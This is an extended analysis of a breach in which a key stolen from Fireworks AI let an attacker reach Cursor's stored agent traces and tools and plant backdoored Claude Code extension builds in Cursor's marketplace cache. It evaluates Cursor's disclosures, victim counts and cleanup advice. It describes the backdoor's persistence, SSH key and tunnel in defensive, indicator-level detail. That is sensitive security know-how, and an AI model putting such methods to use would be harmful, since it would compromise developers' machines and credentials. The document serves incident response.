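Cursor gave no counts for any of these, and "select", "limited" and "some" could each describe a large amount. The support credentials may have mattered most to the users affected. People send a password or key to a support team because something isn't working, then forget about it. The attacker could have used those credentials against the users' own systems without the malicious extension. Cursor could have reduced this risk by deleting credentials from support messages as they arrived.

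Cursor said that the stolen traces came only from sessions with Privacy Mode off, and that the attack did not affect the "prompts and code" of people who use Privacy Mode. It did not say directly whether the conversation summaries also came only from sessions with the setting off.

### From the tools to the marketplace cache

Cursor described the last key in the chain as "a stolen credential from the exposed data from our internal system" but did not name the system. The key could plausibly have been in the archived source code, because programmers often leave keys in code while testing and forget to remove them. Cursor later began scanning all its code repositories for secrets, which fits that explanation, though many companies would do the same after any breach.

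Wherever it came from, the credential let the attacker write to the marketplace cache, from which users' editors download their extensions.

A credential that powerful should not have been stored in internal data that an intruder could read. Cursor could also have compared each cached file with the original on Open VSX before sending it to users, and the altered Claude Code packages would have failed that comparison. Cursor either had no such check or had one that the attacker could avoid.

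### What Cursor says the attacker did not reach

The most important item on Cursor's list of unaffected systems is the Cursor app, because an attacker who controlled its updates could have reached every Cursor user, including people who had never installed Claude Code. Cursor says it releases the app and its updates from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never entered. It also says the attack did not expose any of its release signing keys, which prove that an update comes from Cursor.

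Cursor also listed these as unaffected:

- the production systems and infrastructure that run Cursor
- data that users are sending to Cursor now, and requests that AI models were processing
- customers' code repositories
- Grok Bot, other SpaceX products and "Cloud Agents for customer teams", which are coding agents that run on Cursor's servers

Some of these assurances cover less than they seem to. The attacker wrote to a cache from which thousands of people could download software, and most engineers would call that a production system. Cursor must have meant something narrower by the term, perhaps the servers behind the editor and its AI features.

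Cursor says the attacker did not get into customers' code repositories. But a coding agent's traces can contain pieces of the files it reads, as Cursor implies when it limits its assurance about prompts and code to people who use Privacy Mode. The attacker could therefore have obtained some of a company's code without entering its repository.

There is no independent evidence for or against most of this list. Cursor says in its account that external forensics experts supported its investigation, but does not name them. Fireworks identified its investigators as Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

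### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks found the first breach on 6 October. According to David's summary of the company's first bulletin, an intruder had used Fireworks' internal credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which test how well an AI model performs. Some customers had stored access keys and tokens in those variables. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

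On 9 November, Fireworks expanded its earlier description of the early October breach. It said the breach had affected account and billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", Claims Journal reported. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

The later breach began on 23 October, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, according to the bulletin that Greig quotes, an intruder used the provider "to reach Fireworks development machines" and ran an unauthorised program there. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report in which a person familiar with the matter said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion the day it happened and saw no successful intrusion into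 its customer-facing systems after 25 October. However, closing off Fireworks' systems would not have stopped anyone from using a key already copied from them.

Neither company has said which breach exposed Cursor's key. The published details fit the early October breach slightly better, because that is the one in which Fireworks reported the theft of customers' secrets. A company might save the key to its storage bucket as an environment variable so that a job could fetch its data.

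The attacker could also have got in through the later breach, since development machines often contain keys to training data. That breach came only five days before the malicious extension, but this would probably be enough time to copy the bucket, search it for passwords and work through Cursor's tools, especially with automated searches. The attacker would also have needed time to alter the extension, which could have been prepared earlier.

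It is also unclear whether the same people attacked both companies. Fireworks linked the early October breach to a financially motivated group involved in LLMjacking, the theft and resale of access to large language models. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks gave no information about who carried out the later one. Greig cites Google researchers who found that some groups in this trade specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others, so someone may have bought or received Cursor's key from the original thief. The malicious extension collected the names of environment variables containing KEY and TOKEN, which would interest people who resell AI access, but also almost any other credential thief.

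### When Fireworks warned its customers

Cursor has not said when, or whether, Fireworks warned it about the key. Two other customers have given dates. Notion (2026), which makes software for notes and shared documents, did so in a day-by-day account, and the ride-hailing company Uber did so in notices to state authorities. The Uber notice described in Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) refers only to "a service provider", which David identifies as Fireworks.

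| Event | Uber | Notion | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder accessed the customer's data | 7 October | No date given | No date given |
| Fireworks warned the customer | 9 October | 2 November, with a more serious warning on 6 November | No date given |
| Customer cut off Fireworks | 9 October | By the morning of 3 November | No date given |
| Customer began to notify people or authorities | 10 November | 9 November | 30 October for the extension; no date given for the traces |

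On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning anyway and deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said customer data might be involved. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion found AI chat transcripts in it.

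*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be matched to anyone. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links Notion's loss to the later Fireworks breach. If that is right, Notion received its first warning nine days after Fireworks detected the intrusion.

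A warning to Cursor on that schedule would have come too late to prevent the attack. By the evening of 2 November, the malicious copies were gone and Cursor had blocked the last attacker activity it has reported.

Uber's provider, by contrast, warned it two days after the intruder used the stolen credentials. Uber cut the connection that day, then took until 13 October to establish that the intruder had accessed its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). If Cursor had received a similar warning on 9 October, it would have had almost three weeks to disable the key and search for other stolen credentials.

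Fireworks said in November that it had notified every customer affected by the early October breach, but the press accounts do not give the dates of those notices. Cursor says its own monitoring found the unauthorised activity and does not mention a warning from Fireworks. The two companies were in contact by 10 November at the latest, when Claims Journal published the spokesperson's remark about working with Cursor.

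### Did Cursor know about the intruder before 29 October?

In Cursor's numbered account, the theft from the bucket and the tools comes first. Cursor's monitoring then finds the unauthorised activity, and Cursor disables the Fireworks key and starts to replace credentials. The attacker publishes the malicious extension after that. The later items run in date order, from 29 October to 1 November, which suggests that the whole list is chronological and that Cursor was already looking for the intruder when the malicious copies appeared.

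Cursor did not date the discovery, and the order of its account could mislead because it may have grouped its whole response under one heading, including work it did after 29 October. It also did not say what its monitoring had detected. Someone with a valid key can look like a normal user. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's systems raised no alert for this reason. Cursor could have missed the copying from its bucket in the same way and noticed the intruder only later, inside its tools.

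Cursor's service disruptions offer a clue. As part of the response it described before the extension, Cursor temporarily disabled internal and product services "well beyond what the evidence required". Pingoru's *Multiple services degraded* (2026), a copy of a Cursor status notice, also lists the company's other recent incidents:

- **28 October:** "Multiple services degraded", rated major
- **29 October:** four minor incidents, two involving Cloud Agents, one involving the automatic review feature and one involving VS Code extensions
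- **31 October:** another "Multiple services degraded", rated minor

The incident with VS Code extensions on 29 October probably reflects the closure of the marketplace. Pingoru gives times in UTC, and if its dates are also in UTC, the major disruption on the 28th began more than nine hours before the first malicious copy became available. That disruption could have been the precautionary shutdown that Cursor describes, in which case Cursor knew about the intruder by then.

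The disruption could also have been an ordinary fault, since the status entries do not give a cause. It is consistent with an earlier discovery, but it is weak evidence of one without a statement from Cursor.

How Cursor's response looks depends on when it discovered the intruder. If it found out only on 29 October, it closed the marketplace and started replacing keys promptly. If it knew earlier, the attacker published the extension while Cursor was already replacing keys, with a credential Cursor had not yet disabled. Cursor says it replaced exposed credentials "highest risk first", and one that can change software on thousands of computers belongs near the top of that list. In that case, Cursor had either failed to realise that the attacker had the credential or not reached it in time.

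Even then, Cursor would have a fair defence, because a company in the middle of a breach doesn't know everything the intruder has copied, and replacing credentials too quickly can break the services that use them. The wording of its first security notice is harder to defend. Cursor wrote on 29 October that "today" it had identified an incident involving a specific extension package. If it already knew about a wider intrusion, that sentence was true of the extension but misleading about the attack.

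### The attacker's activity after the first notice

The rebuilt marketplace was already back online on 1 November, when Cursor blocked the last attacker activity it has seen. Readers of the first notice could not have known that the attacker was still active.

Cursor did not say what the attacker tried on 1 November or which system they targeted. A failed login with an old key would be minor, but an attempt with a credential Cursor hadn't known about would suggest that the clean-up was incomplete. Cursor also didn't say whether it had blocked everything the attacker tried on the two days before. The disruption that Pingoru recorded on 31 October began at 11:04 p.m. Pacific Time on the 30th. It may have been another precaution, but the notice gives no cause.

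By 13 November, Cursor had seen no activity for nearly two weeks. This supports its belief that the incident was contained, to the extent that its monitoring is reliable.

### How responsibility divides between Cursor and Fireworks AI

Cursor opened its explanation with "It started at Fireworks" and said that Fireworks had exposed the key. It also accepted some of the blame, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It apologised and said that "we can and must do better".

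In its reported statements, Fireworks has neither accepted nor disputed Cursor's account of the key. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg, it said it takes the matter "very seriously" and is supporting customers directly. For the later breach, Fireworks pointed to its own supplier, the cloud provider.

Cursor's stolen data contained what the intruder needed to go further. Notion, by comparison, was able to describe its loss as "not a breach of our systems" because the intruder took its data from Fireworks and, as far as Notion has reported, went no further. Uber says the stolen credentials did not open its other systems.

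If Cursor's account is correct, Fireworks is responsible for losing the key. Cursor decided what data the key could open and how long to keep that data. Cursor was also responsible for removing passwords from the traces, protecting its tools and controlling who could write to the marketplace cache. Any one of those safeguards might have stopped the attack before it reached a user's computer. Based on the facts Cursor has published, it therefore bears most of the responsibility for the malicious extension.

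The date of Fireworks' warning is missing, and it could change how much responsibility each company bears. If Fireworks knew in early October that someone had stolen the key and did not tell Cursor, Cursor lost several weeks in which it could have stopped the attack. If Fireworks did tell Cursor, Cursor left a stolen key working until its own monitoring triggered an alert.

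## How many people were affected, and did the estimate change?

Cursor never changed its estimate of up to 5,000 users, but it later described them more precisely. In October it called them "affected", which suggested that they all had the malicious extension. By 13 November it described them as people who had requested certain files and might have received a malicious one. It has not published how many computers ran the code or how many, if any, the attacker entered. In its November post, Cursor also disclosed that the attacker had taken data about other people, who may never have installed Claude Code.

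### One figure in three texts

In its first security notice, Cursor wrote that "At most 5,000 users were affected" and promised to contact them directly. Its post on X, which The Hacker News quoted, also described the incident as "impacting at most 5,000 users".

When Cursor revised the notice late the next morning, it removed the figure without replacing it, so readers who saw only the revised text could not tell where the press had found the number. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) compared the revised notice with BleepingComputer's report that up to 5,000 developers were exposed, and concluded that "That figure is BleepingComputer's." The attribution was wrong, but it was a fair reading of Cursor's page on 1 November.

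Cursor included the number again in the incident update, this time writing that at most 5,000 users who had requested "specific cached versions of the extension" on 29 October "potentially received the malicious build".

The last wording is weaker than the first and probably closer to what Cursor knew. A store's records can show that an editor requested a file, and usually that the server sent it, but not whether the file ran or what happened on the computer afterwards.

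Some people who requested one of those versions may not have received a malicious copy. Anthropic appears to have had genuine releases under the same version numbers, so a request made before the attacker swapped the files could have returned a clean one. The known malicious packages were for Windows and for Macs with Apple processors, and a request from a Linux computer should have returned a different package. Some downloads also fail partway. If Cursor counted requests for the whole of 29 October, as its wording allows, the total also includes people who made requests outside the exposure window.

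Oddly, the ceiling stayed at 5,000 after Cursor found a second malicious version, although the first notice had given that figure for version 2.1.313 alone. If Cursor had counted only requests for that version, adding 2.1.312 should have raised the total, unless the original estimate was already high enough to cover both. Cursor may instead have counted everyone who requested any version of Claude Code while the malicious copies were up. Cursor removed the figure on 30 October and has not said why, but it may have needed to recount.

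### Two meanings of "affected"

Cursor's first notice included a second, stricter test of who had been affected, a short command that searches a reader's computer for the attacker's SSH key. If the command finds the key, Cursor wrote, "your machine is impacted". If not, the command prints "machine not impacted".

The page used "affected" at the top for people who might have received the file, and "impacted" further down for computers on which the malicious code had run and added its key. A developer could therefore be among the 5,000 "affected" users and have a machine that was "not impacted". Cursor's post on X added to the confusion by using "impacting" for the 5,000.

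In November, Cursor began using "affected" more broadly. It said that the "vast majority of customers were not affected" and that it had contacted each customer who was. By then it was also discussing stolen data, so an affected customer might have had no connection to the extension.

### How many computers did the code run on?

Cursor has given a figure only for requests for the file, and much more has to happen after a request before someone loses control of their computer.

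| Group | Cursor's public figure | Where a count could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Users who requested one of the versions | At most 5,000 | Cursor's marketplace records |
| Users who received a malicious copy | No separate figure; some or all of the 5,000 | Download records, or file hashes on users' computers |
| Users whose computers ran the malicious code | None | Searches for the attacker's key, or records from the attacker's server |
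| Users whose computers the attacker entered | None | Login records from users' computers or the attacker's server |

Each group can be no larger than the one above it. Hall found that the code needed no action from the user, so the second and third groups are probably close in size. But an editor that is already open generally keeps using the old version of an extension until the user restarts the editor or reloads its extensions, so a developer who heard the warning in time could have deleted the new copy before it ran.

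The biggest drop is probably between the third group and the fourth, since remote login usually failed. But some developers already had SSH switched on, so the fourth group may not be empty. In the incident update, Cursor neither reports a login to a user's computer nor rules one out.

Cursor could have learned more about the third group by asking users to report the results of its check. In the revised notice, Cursor told users to run the check and clean up if they found the key, but did not ask them to report back. The attacker may have had better figures, because the reports the code sent back would have been close to a list of victims.

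### Is 5,000 a reliable ceiling?

No independent count has appeared. Rojas, writing on 20 November, a week after the incident update, still used Cursor's figure. Outside researchers could analyze the malicious extension, but it contains no record of how many people downloaded it. A security company could count the infected machines among its own customers, but that would give only a minimum.

"At most" is a strong claim, and Cursor has not explained how it arrived at the number. It said it notified affected users by email and in the editor, so it could link at least some requests to accounts, but it is less clear whether it could link all of them. If it estimated the rest from network addresses, it could have undercounted, because everyone in an office may share one address.

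The 5,000 users could also represent more than 5,000 computers, because one user could have received copies on both a desktop at work and a laptop at home.

Neither the notices nor the incident update gives the number of Cursor users who have the Claude Code extension, which would allow a rough check of the 5,000 ceiling. With automatic updates on, a large share of the Claude Code users who had Cursor open during the exposure window could have requested a malicious copy. A ceiling of 5,000 would look about right if 20,000 people had the extension, but surprisingly low if several hundred thousand did.

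There is no sign that Cursor understated how many people were affected. It gave a figure of 5,000 within a day and did not raise it after two weeks of investigation. But the figure is Cursor's own, and it comes from records that only Cursor has described.

### How the press changed the claim

Cursor's first wording was vague enough to be misread. On 30 October The Hacker News quoted Cursor accurately, but then summarised the figure as at most 5,000 users "who installed the malicious version", although Cursor had not said that they all installed it.

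24/7 Wall St.'s *Cursor finds a trojanized Claude Code extension exposing up to 5,000 users* (2026) changed the claim in a different way. It was commenting on a post from Polymarket, a prediction market company, which said the extension was "potentially affecting up to 5,000 users". The commentary dropped "potentially" and referred to machines instead of users, giving the figure as "up to 5,000 developer machines exposed".

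"Exposed" is a reasonable word for someone who might have downloaded the file, but many readers will take it to mean that an attacker reached their data. Rojas wrote more carefully that the attack exposed up to 5,000 developers to an "attempted" backdoor. "Attempted" makes clear that the backdoor may not have worked, but the sentence still assumes that the developers received it.

CyberSec24's article said that up to 5,000 people "may have received" the extension, but its headline made a much stronger claim with the words "Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users".

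Some outlets kept the distinction between potential reach and confirmed compromise. Windows Forum's *Cursor Links Claude Code Extension Attack to Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) said the malicious versions "may have reached up to 5,000 users" and advised administrators to investigate rather than assume that the attacker had got in. The best short description of the figure in the coverage came from Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026), which called 5,000 the "potential reach of the distribution", not a confirmed number of compromised devices. Both articles came out on 14 November, after Cursor had published more exact wording that reporters on 30 October did not have.

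### The people whose data the attacker took

The incident update added people who were at risk for a different reason. The attacker had copied stored records on the way to the marketplace, and those records could concern someone who had never used Claude Code. Cursor gave upper limits for two groups:

- Fewer than 0.05% of users had coding agent traces exposed.
- Less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials, a type of access key, exposed.

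These percentages are hard to convert into numbers of people because Cursor gave no total for users or customers in the update. A rate of 0.05% is 1 in 2,000, and 0.01% is 1 in 10,000. The table shows the resulting limits for some example totals, which are not estimates of Cursor's size.

| Total number of users or customers | 0.05% limit, for users with exposed traces | 0.01% limit, for customers with exposed API credentials |
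|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 million | Fewer than 500 | Fewer than 100 |
| 10 million | Fewer than 5,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |

Cursor gave the limit for the extension as a number and the limit for exposed traces as a percentage of users, which makes the two hard to compare. For a service with a million users, the extension's limit of 5,000 would be ten times the limit of 500 for exposed traces. The two limits would be equal at 10 million users.

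Cursor's wording also leaves it unclear whether the 0.05% is a share of all users or only of those not using Privacy Mode. The sentence begins "For users not using Privacy Mode" and then gives the share of "users". Radar Digital took this to mean a share of the people outside Privacy Mode, while CyberSec24 reported it as a share of all users. If Cursor had a million users and 600,000 of them used Privacy Mode, CyberSec24's reading would mean that fewer than 500 people had traces exposed. Radar Digital's would apply the 0.05% to the other 400,000, which gives fewer than 200.

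Cursor must have had a more exact number, because it couldn't have notified every affected user without a list. It said that it had identified and notified every user whose traces were exposed, and that anyone who had not heard from it was not in the traces.

### Why users and customers are different bases

One percentage is of users and the other is of customers, so readers can't compare them directly or conclude that one in five users with exposed traces also lost a credential. A user is normally one person, but a customer can be one person with a subscription or a company that pays for thousands of developers. Someone on a free plan may be a user without being a customer.

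Suppose a million users belonged to 50,000 customers. The 0.01% limit would then mean that fewer than five customers had exposed API credentials, but one of them could be a company with 2,000 developers. A key to that company's systems could affect all of them and the company's own customers.

This assumes that Cursor used the words in their usual senses, which is not certain. Elsewhere in the update, it wrote about what to do "if customers installed" the malicious extension, clearly meaning individual people. If "customers" has the same meaning in the percentage, the two bases could be nearly identical.

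The figure also counts customers, not keys. Cursor said it emailed team administrators "a list of the specific keys to rotate", which suggests that some teams had several. The figure covers only API credentials, so an ordinary password in a trace may not be counted. CyberSec24 also changed the claim by writing that these customers had credentials "compromised". Treating a copied key as compromised is sensible security practice, but Cursor had said only that the keys were exposed. It did not say how many the attacker had tried to use.

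### The group without a number

Cursor gave no figure for people whose support or business data the attacker may have obtained. It said only that it had notified these customers directly.

This could be the largest group, because one file of contact details or usage figures can cover many people, while a trace covers a single session. It also includes users who had sent credentials to Cursor's support team, who are among those with the most to lose. Cursor gave its 0.01% figure while describing the credentials in the traces, so the figure may not include credentials in the support messages.

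The groups also can't be added together, because a developer who requested the extension, appeared in the traces and wrote to support could have been counted three times. The only overall measure Cursor has given is its statement that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, which sets no useful upper limit on the number of people involved.

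## What were affected developers told to do, and was it enough?

Cursor told developers who might have received the malicious extension to look for the attacker's SSH key, clean the computer if they found it, and replace any credentials the computer could reach. This was sound advice for a computer that had the key, although Cursor said nothing about saving evidence and little about when to rebuild. The advice was less useful to developers who found no key, because Cursor's check classed their computers as "not impacted", which a missing key cannot prove.

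Cleaning a computer would not help customers whose credentials were in the stolen traces or support messages. Cursor emailed team administrators a list of exposed keys to replace and asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them.

### Why removing or updating the extension was not enough

Uninstalling the extension left the attacker's key, the tunnel script and the persistence settings in place, because they were outside its folder. Owen warned that updating does not remove the persistence either, and that the bugs in the backdoor "do not make you safe".

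Automatic updates could also hide the problem. Once the marketplace reopened, an editor could replace 2.1.313 with Anthropic's clean 2.1.314. A developer who checked the version number a few days later might have seen a safe release on a computer that still had the attacker's key.

### Step 1: Look for the attacker's key

Cursor published a short command for each operating system. The Mac command searches the user's authorized_keys file for "svc-telemetry", the label on the attacker's key. The Windows command also searches a second file, where Windows keeps administrators' SSH keys.

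The key is a sensible first thing to look for because it remains after the extension is gone. The search takes seconds and needs no security software.

However, the command searches only the home folder of whoever runs it. A company's IT staff could run it under their own account, search the wrong folder and get a clean result for an infected computer. Cursor warned Mac users not to run the removal script as root, the account with full control of the system, but gave no such warning about the check. The Mac command also hides errors, so if it cannot open a key file, it shows the same result as it would for a clean one.

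Hall recommended checking the key's fingerprint, a short string computed from the key itself, instead of relying only on the label, which is text an attacker can change. Cursor listed the fingerprint in its notice but did not use it in the check.

### Step 2: Search the logs

Cursor next told readers to search their "endpoint, network, and extension-installation telemetry" for indicators of compromise. This telemetry consists of security software's records of what each computer ran, which addresses it contacted and which extensions it installed. The records can reveal an infected computer even if nobody ran the check on it or someone has since deleted the key. Few individual developers have such records, so this step mainly helps companies.

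A connection to the attacker's server is strong evidence that the code ran. The code also used certain services to look up the computer's public IP address, but a request to one of them is weak evidence because, as Cursor pointed out, those services are legitimate.

One of the indicators Cursor listed, the command that switches on Remote Login, was likely to mislead Mac administrators. The malicious code skipped that command when it ran with an ordinary user's rights, so a team that searched only for the command would have found nothing on most infected Macs.

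### Step 3: Isolate the computer

Cursor told readers to isolate any computer that showed signs of the malicious code or the backdoor, which normally means disconnecting it from the network. This closes the tunnel and stops an intruder from using the computer to reach others. The step was less urgent because the attacker's server was already offline when Cursor gave this advice, but it was still worthwhile because anyone who had logged in earlier could have left another way in.

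Cursor did not tell readers to save evidence before cleaning up. Its removal script deletes the attacker's key and the files around it, and their dates could help show when the code ran. CodeReport Global's *Claude Code 2.1.313 Backdoor* (2026) advised organisations to save the extension package, SSH files, start-up settings and activity records first. The site is a weak authority because its author is unnamed and offers paid repairs, but the advice is standard practice.

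### Step 4: Remove the backdoor and decide whether to rebuild

Cursor supplied separate scripts for macOS and Windows that remove the malicious extension, its persistence mechanism and the attacker's key, and stop any running tunnel. Using a script is safer than removing these by hand because the parts restart one another. On a Mac, for example, if someone stops the tunnel but leaves the LaunchAgent in place, the LaunchAgent will soon start a new tunnel.

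The Mac script has to run as the affected user because the files are in that user's account. The Windows script needs administrator rights, probably because the malicious scheduled task may run as SYSTEM. Both scripts return an error code if anything remains, so a company can run them on many computers and identify the failures.

Running the scripts required some trust in Cursor, whose store had just delivered malicious code. Cursor asked Windows users to download a file and run it as an administrator, with PowerShell's usual restrictions on scripts turned off. Cautious users could at least read both scripts first, since they are plain text.

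The scripts' larger limit is that they remove only what the known code installed. An attacker who had logged in could have added a second key, installed another program or changed the developer's source code. Erasing the computer and reinstalling everything from trusted copies removes most such changes, but altered source code could return with the developer's project files.

Cursor told readers to "assess whether the host should be rebuilt" but did not explain how to decide. CodeReport Global also left the decision to the reader. The published analyses of the code suggest checking whether the SSH service was on at any time between the code's first run and the shutdown of the attacker's server. If it was off throughout, the attacker could not have logged in through the tunnel, and the removal script should be enough. If it was on, or nobody can tell, rebuilding is safer. For a computer that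 accepts SSH connections directly from the internet, the period to check lasts until someone removes the key.

Login records can help, but they are easy to misread. With the tunnel command that OpenSourceMalware published, the attacker's connection reaches the SSH service from inside the victim's computer. A successful login would therefore be recorded as coming from that computer, and an investigator who looked only for external addresses would miss it.

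### Step 5: Replace credentials from a trusted computer

Cursor advised developers to replace all "credentials and sessions accessible from affected hosts". A session is a logged-in state, such as a browser that stays signed in to a website. Sessions can survive a password change, so developers may also need to sign out everywhere. They should make these changes on a different computer, because an intruder who still has access to the infected one could copy the new credentials too.

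For a working developer, full rotation can mean replacing dozens of passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. The malicious code itself sent only the names of environment variables, so developers with SSH switched off probably didn't need to replace everything. It was still reasonable general advice, because many people cannot be sure that SSH was off, and replacing a key is usually much less work than cleaning up after someone misuses it.

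Cursor listed replacing credentials as the last step, but a developer with a second computer can do it from there without waiting for the clean-up. If an attacker logged in, any credentials they copied will work from anywhere until the developer replaces them.

### Could the check miss an infected computer?

The check could miss an infected computer. Because the malicious code suppressed nearly all its errors, it could probably fail to add the key and still install persistence and send its report. There are several ways in which the check could give the wrong impression:

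- **The code could not change the key file.** Some companies manage authorized_keys centrally and prevent users from editing it.
- **Something removed the key later.** Management software may regularly restore a company's approved list of keys. That would delete the attacker's key but leave the LaunchAgent or scheduled task.
- **The file already contained the label.** Hall found that the code looked only for the words "svc-telemetry" and added nothing if they were there. A company with its own key under that name would get a positive result, compare the fingerprint and might dismiss the alarm, although the rest of the code had run.
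- **The malicious copy had not run yet.** An editor that was already open could have downloaded the update without loading it. The check would correctly find no key, but the code could add one after the next restart.

The last case is probably the most common, because many developers leave their editor open for days. Cursor gave removal instructions only to people who found the key, so a developer with a clean result was not told to delete the malicious copy. An automatic update might have helped, but only if it replaced that copy before the code loaded.

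In the other cases, the missing key also limits the harm, because the attacker could not have used it to log in. If SSH was on, they could still have tried to guess a password through the tunnel. Either way, the attacker would already have the details that the code had sent.

For most people, a clean result was still good evidence, since developers can normally edit their own key file. Cursor could easily have improved the check by having it print only "No key found" and search for the other traces listed in the revised notice. The table shows the main traces for a Mac.

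| Trace on a Mac | What it shows | Does Cursor's check look for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's key in authorized_keys | The code ran and added the key | Yes |
| Hidden files named .smt and .smtk in the user's .config folder | The code saved its tunnel script | No |
| A LaunchAgent named com.apple.sysmond | The code set itself to restart | No |
| A connection to the attacker's server in network records | The code probably ran and tried to make contact | No |
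| The server's address inside extension.js | The malicious copy arrived, whether or not it ran | No |

Cursor did tell everyone who had installed a malicious version to search for these indicators, whether or not they had found the key. But a developer who has just read "machine not impacted" has little reason to do that search.

### An example: a Mac that updated on the morning of 29 October

Suppose a developer in Seattle starts work at 8:30 a.m. on a MacBook with an Apple processor. At 8:40, Cursor downloads version 2.1.313 of Claude Code in the background. She restarts the editor at 9:15, which loads the new version.

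Within seconds, the code adds the attacker's key, creates the LaunchAgent and sends a report that includes her work email address and the variable name AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY. Remote Login is off, and the code fails to turn it on. The tunnel can connect to the attacker's server, but it leads to a closed port on her Mac. Claude Code works normally, so she notices nothing.

The next day, she sees a warning from Cursor and runs the check, which finds the key. She downloads the removal script, then disconnects from the network. She copies the key file and the LaunchAgent to a USB drive for her employer's security team. Then she runs the script from her own account and confirms that it reports no error.

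She has never switched on Remote Login, and her employer's records show the same, so she and the security team decide not to rebuild her computer. She uses another computer to replace the Amazon key first, because the attacker knows it exists, and then her other credentials.

The decision would be different if she used Remote Login to reach the MacBook from home. The attacker could then have logged in at any time from 9:15 until the server went offline, so she should assume that the attacker has read every file her account can open. She should rebuild the Mac and replace everything at once. Her employer should also check whether anyone has used her credentials on its other systems.

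### How other responders' advice compared

Hall, writing for Phorion, advised organisations to bring in incident response specialists, who investigate break-ins, wherever they found the extension in use. This was a lower threshold than Cursor's, which reserved isolation and removal for computers that showed signs of the backdoor. Phorion benefits commercially when companies take such threats seriously, but Hall's approach would have caught the computers that Cursor's check could miss.

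Windows Forum's milder advice, to look for SSH persistence before assuming a break-in, is compatible with Hall's. His approach suits a company with a security team better than a freelance developer, who would probably have to rely on Cursor's steps.

On 30 October, Microsoft also published guidance on detecting and removing the backdoor, so security teams did not have to depend on Cursor alone. CodeReport Global's advice on credentials was close to Cursor's. It recommended using a trusted computer to replace every credential accessible from an infected one.

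### Customers whose credentials were in traces or support messages

These customers may never have installed Claude Code, and Cursor's check could tell them nothing about credentials stolen from Cursor's own data.

Cursor says it sent team administrators lists of specific keys. These are much more useful than a general warning, because a large company may have thousands of keys. But the administrator still has to work out what each key does, and most of the traces dated from 2025, so the developer who had used a key might have changed jobs since.

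The lists could also be incomplete, and customers whose traces were exposed should not treat them as final. The exposed credentials were ones Cursor had failed to redact from the traces, so finding them required a better search than it had used before. Software can easily recognise keys that follow a fixed format, but it can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

Cursor also asked the services that had issued the credentials to revoke them. An issuer can disable a key even if the customer never opens Cursor's email, but any program still using the key will then stop working, so customers needed to install replacements quickly. Cursor did not say how many services agreed or how long they took. An outside service also cannot revoke a password for a database that the customer runs.

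Revoking a key does not undo what the attacker has already done with it, so customers also needed to check their own records for unfamiliar use. They could not tell how far back to look, because Cursor has not published when the attacker copied the data. The first Fireworks breach came to light on 6 October, so going back at least to the start of that month would be sensible.

Cursor's public account is less clear about credentials in support messages. Cursor said it had directly notified customers whose support data might be involved, and its statement about lists of keys may cover them too. Unlike the people whose data was in the traces, these customers could search their sent messages for anything they had given Cursor's support team.

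### How and when Cursor notified each group

| Group | How Cursor says it notified them | When |
|---|---|---|
| People who may have received the malicious extension | Public notice, in-app notices and email, including to team administrators | Public notice dated 29 October; direct notices from 30 October |
| Users whose traces were exposed | Direct notice to each user | No date given |
| Customers whose credentials were exposed | Email to team administrators with a list of keys | No date given |
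| Customers whose support or business data may have been involved | Direct notice | No date given |

Cursor said it "began" to notify people about the extension on 30 October. That was reasonably fast, but some people may have heard later. Any messages it sent before correcting its notice at 11:30 a.m. may also have named only version 2.1.313.

The missing dates matter more for exposed credentials, because a stolen key works until somebody disables it, while someone with the malicious extension had some protection once the attacker's server was offline. Cursor describes the lists of keys in the same paragraph as the notices of 30 October, but does not say whether it sent the lists that day.

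Cursor said that anyone it had not notified was not in the traces, but developers can rely on this only if Cursor identified everyone who was and every message arrived. An email can go to an old address or a spam folder, and a list sent to a team administrator helps only if the administrator acts on it. Cursor did not say whether individual users without an administrator also received lists of their keys.

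## What did Cursor change, and would it stop a repeat?

Cursor disabled the stolen key, stopped using Fireworks AI to run its models, replaced its credentials and began searching more of its data for stored passwords. These changes should make it harder for an intruder to reach the marketplace cache again. Cursor also checked once that every other extension was authentic, but it has reported no ongoing check that would catch an altered file if an intruder did reach the cache. Before the attack, Cursor offered two optional settings, an update delay and a signature requirement, that could have blocked the malicious copies on some computers.

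### Which measure addresses which step

Cursor listed its measures in the incident update without linking them to the steps of the attack, but most match a step fairly clearly.

| Step of the attack | Measure Cursor reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A key issued to Fireworks opened Cursor's storage bucket | Disabled the key, cut off Fireworks' access to shared data, moved all inference elsewhere and tightened network restrictions on suppliers | Other suppliers may hold similar keys |
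| Traces in the bucket contained working credentials | Extended secret scanning to "other internal data sources" | Whether these sources include traces |
| Those credentials opened tools that Cursor rents | Replaced every exposed credential it found, then all others in its internal systems | Someone could steal the new ones |
| Internal data contained a credential for the cache | Added secret scanning to all code repositories | Scanners miss some passwords |
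| The attacker replaced files in the cache | Checked all other extensions and rebuilt the marketplace | Whether Cursor will repeat the check |

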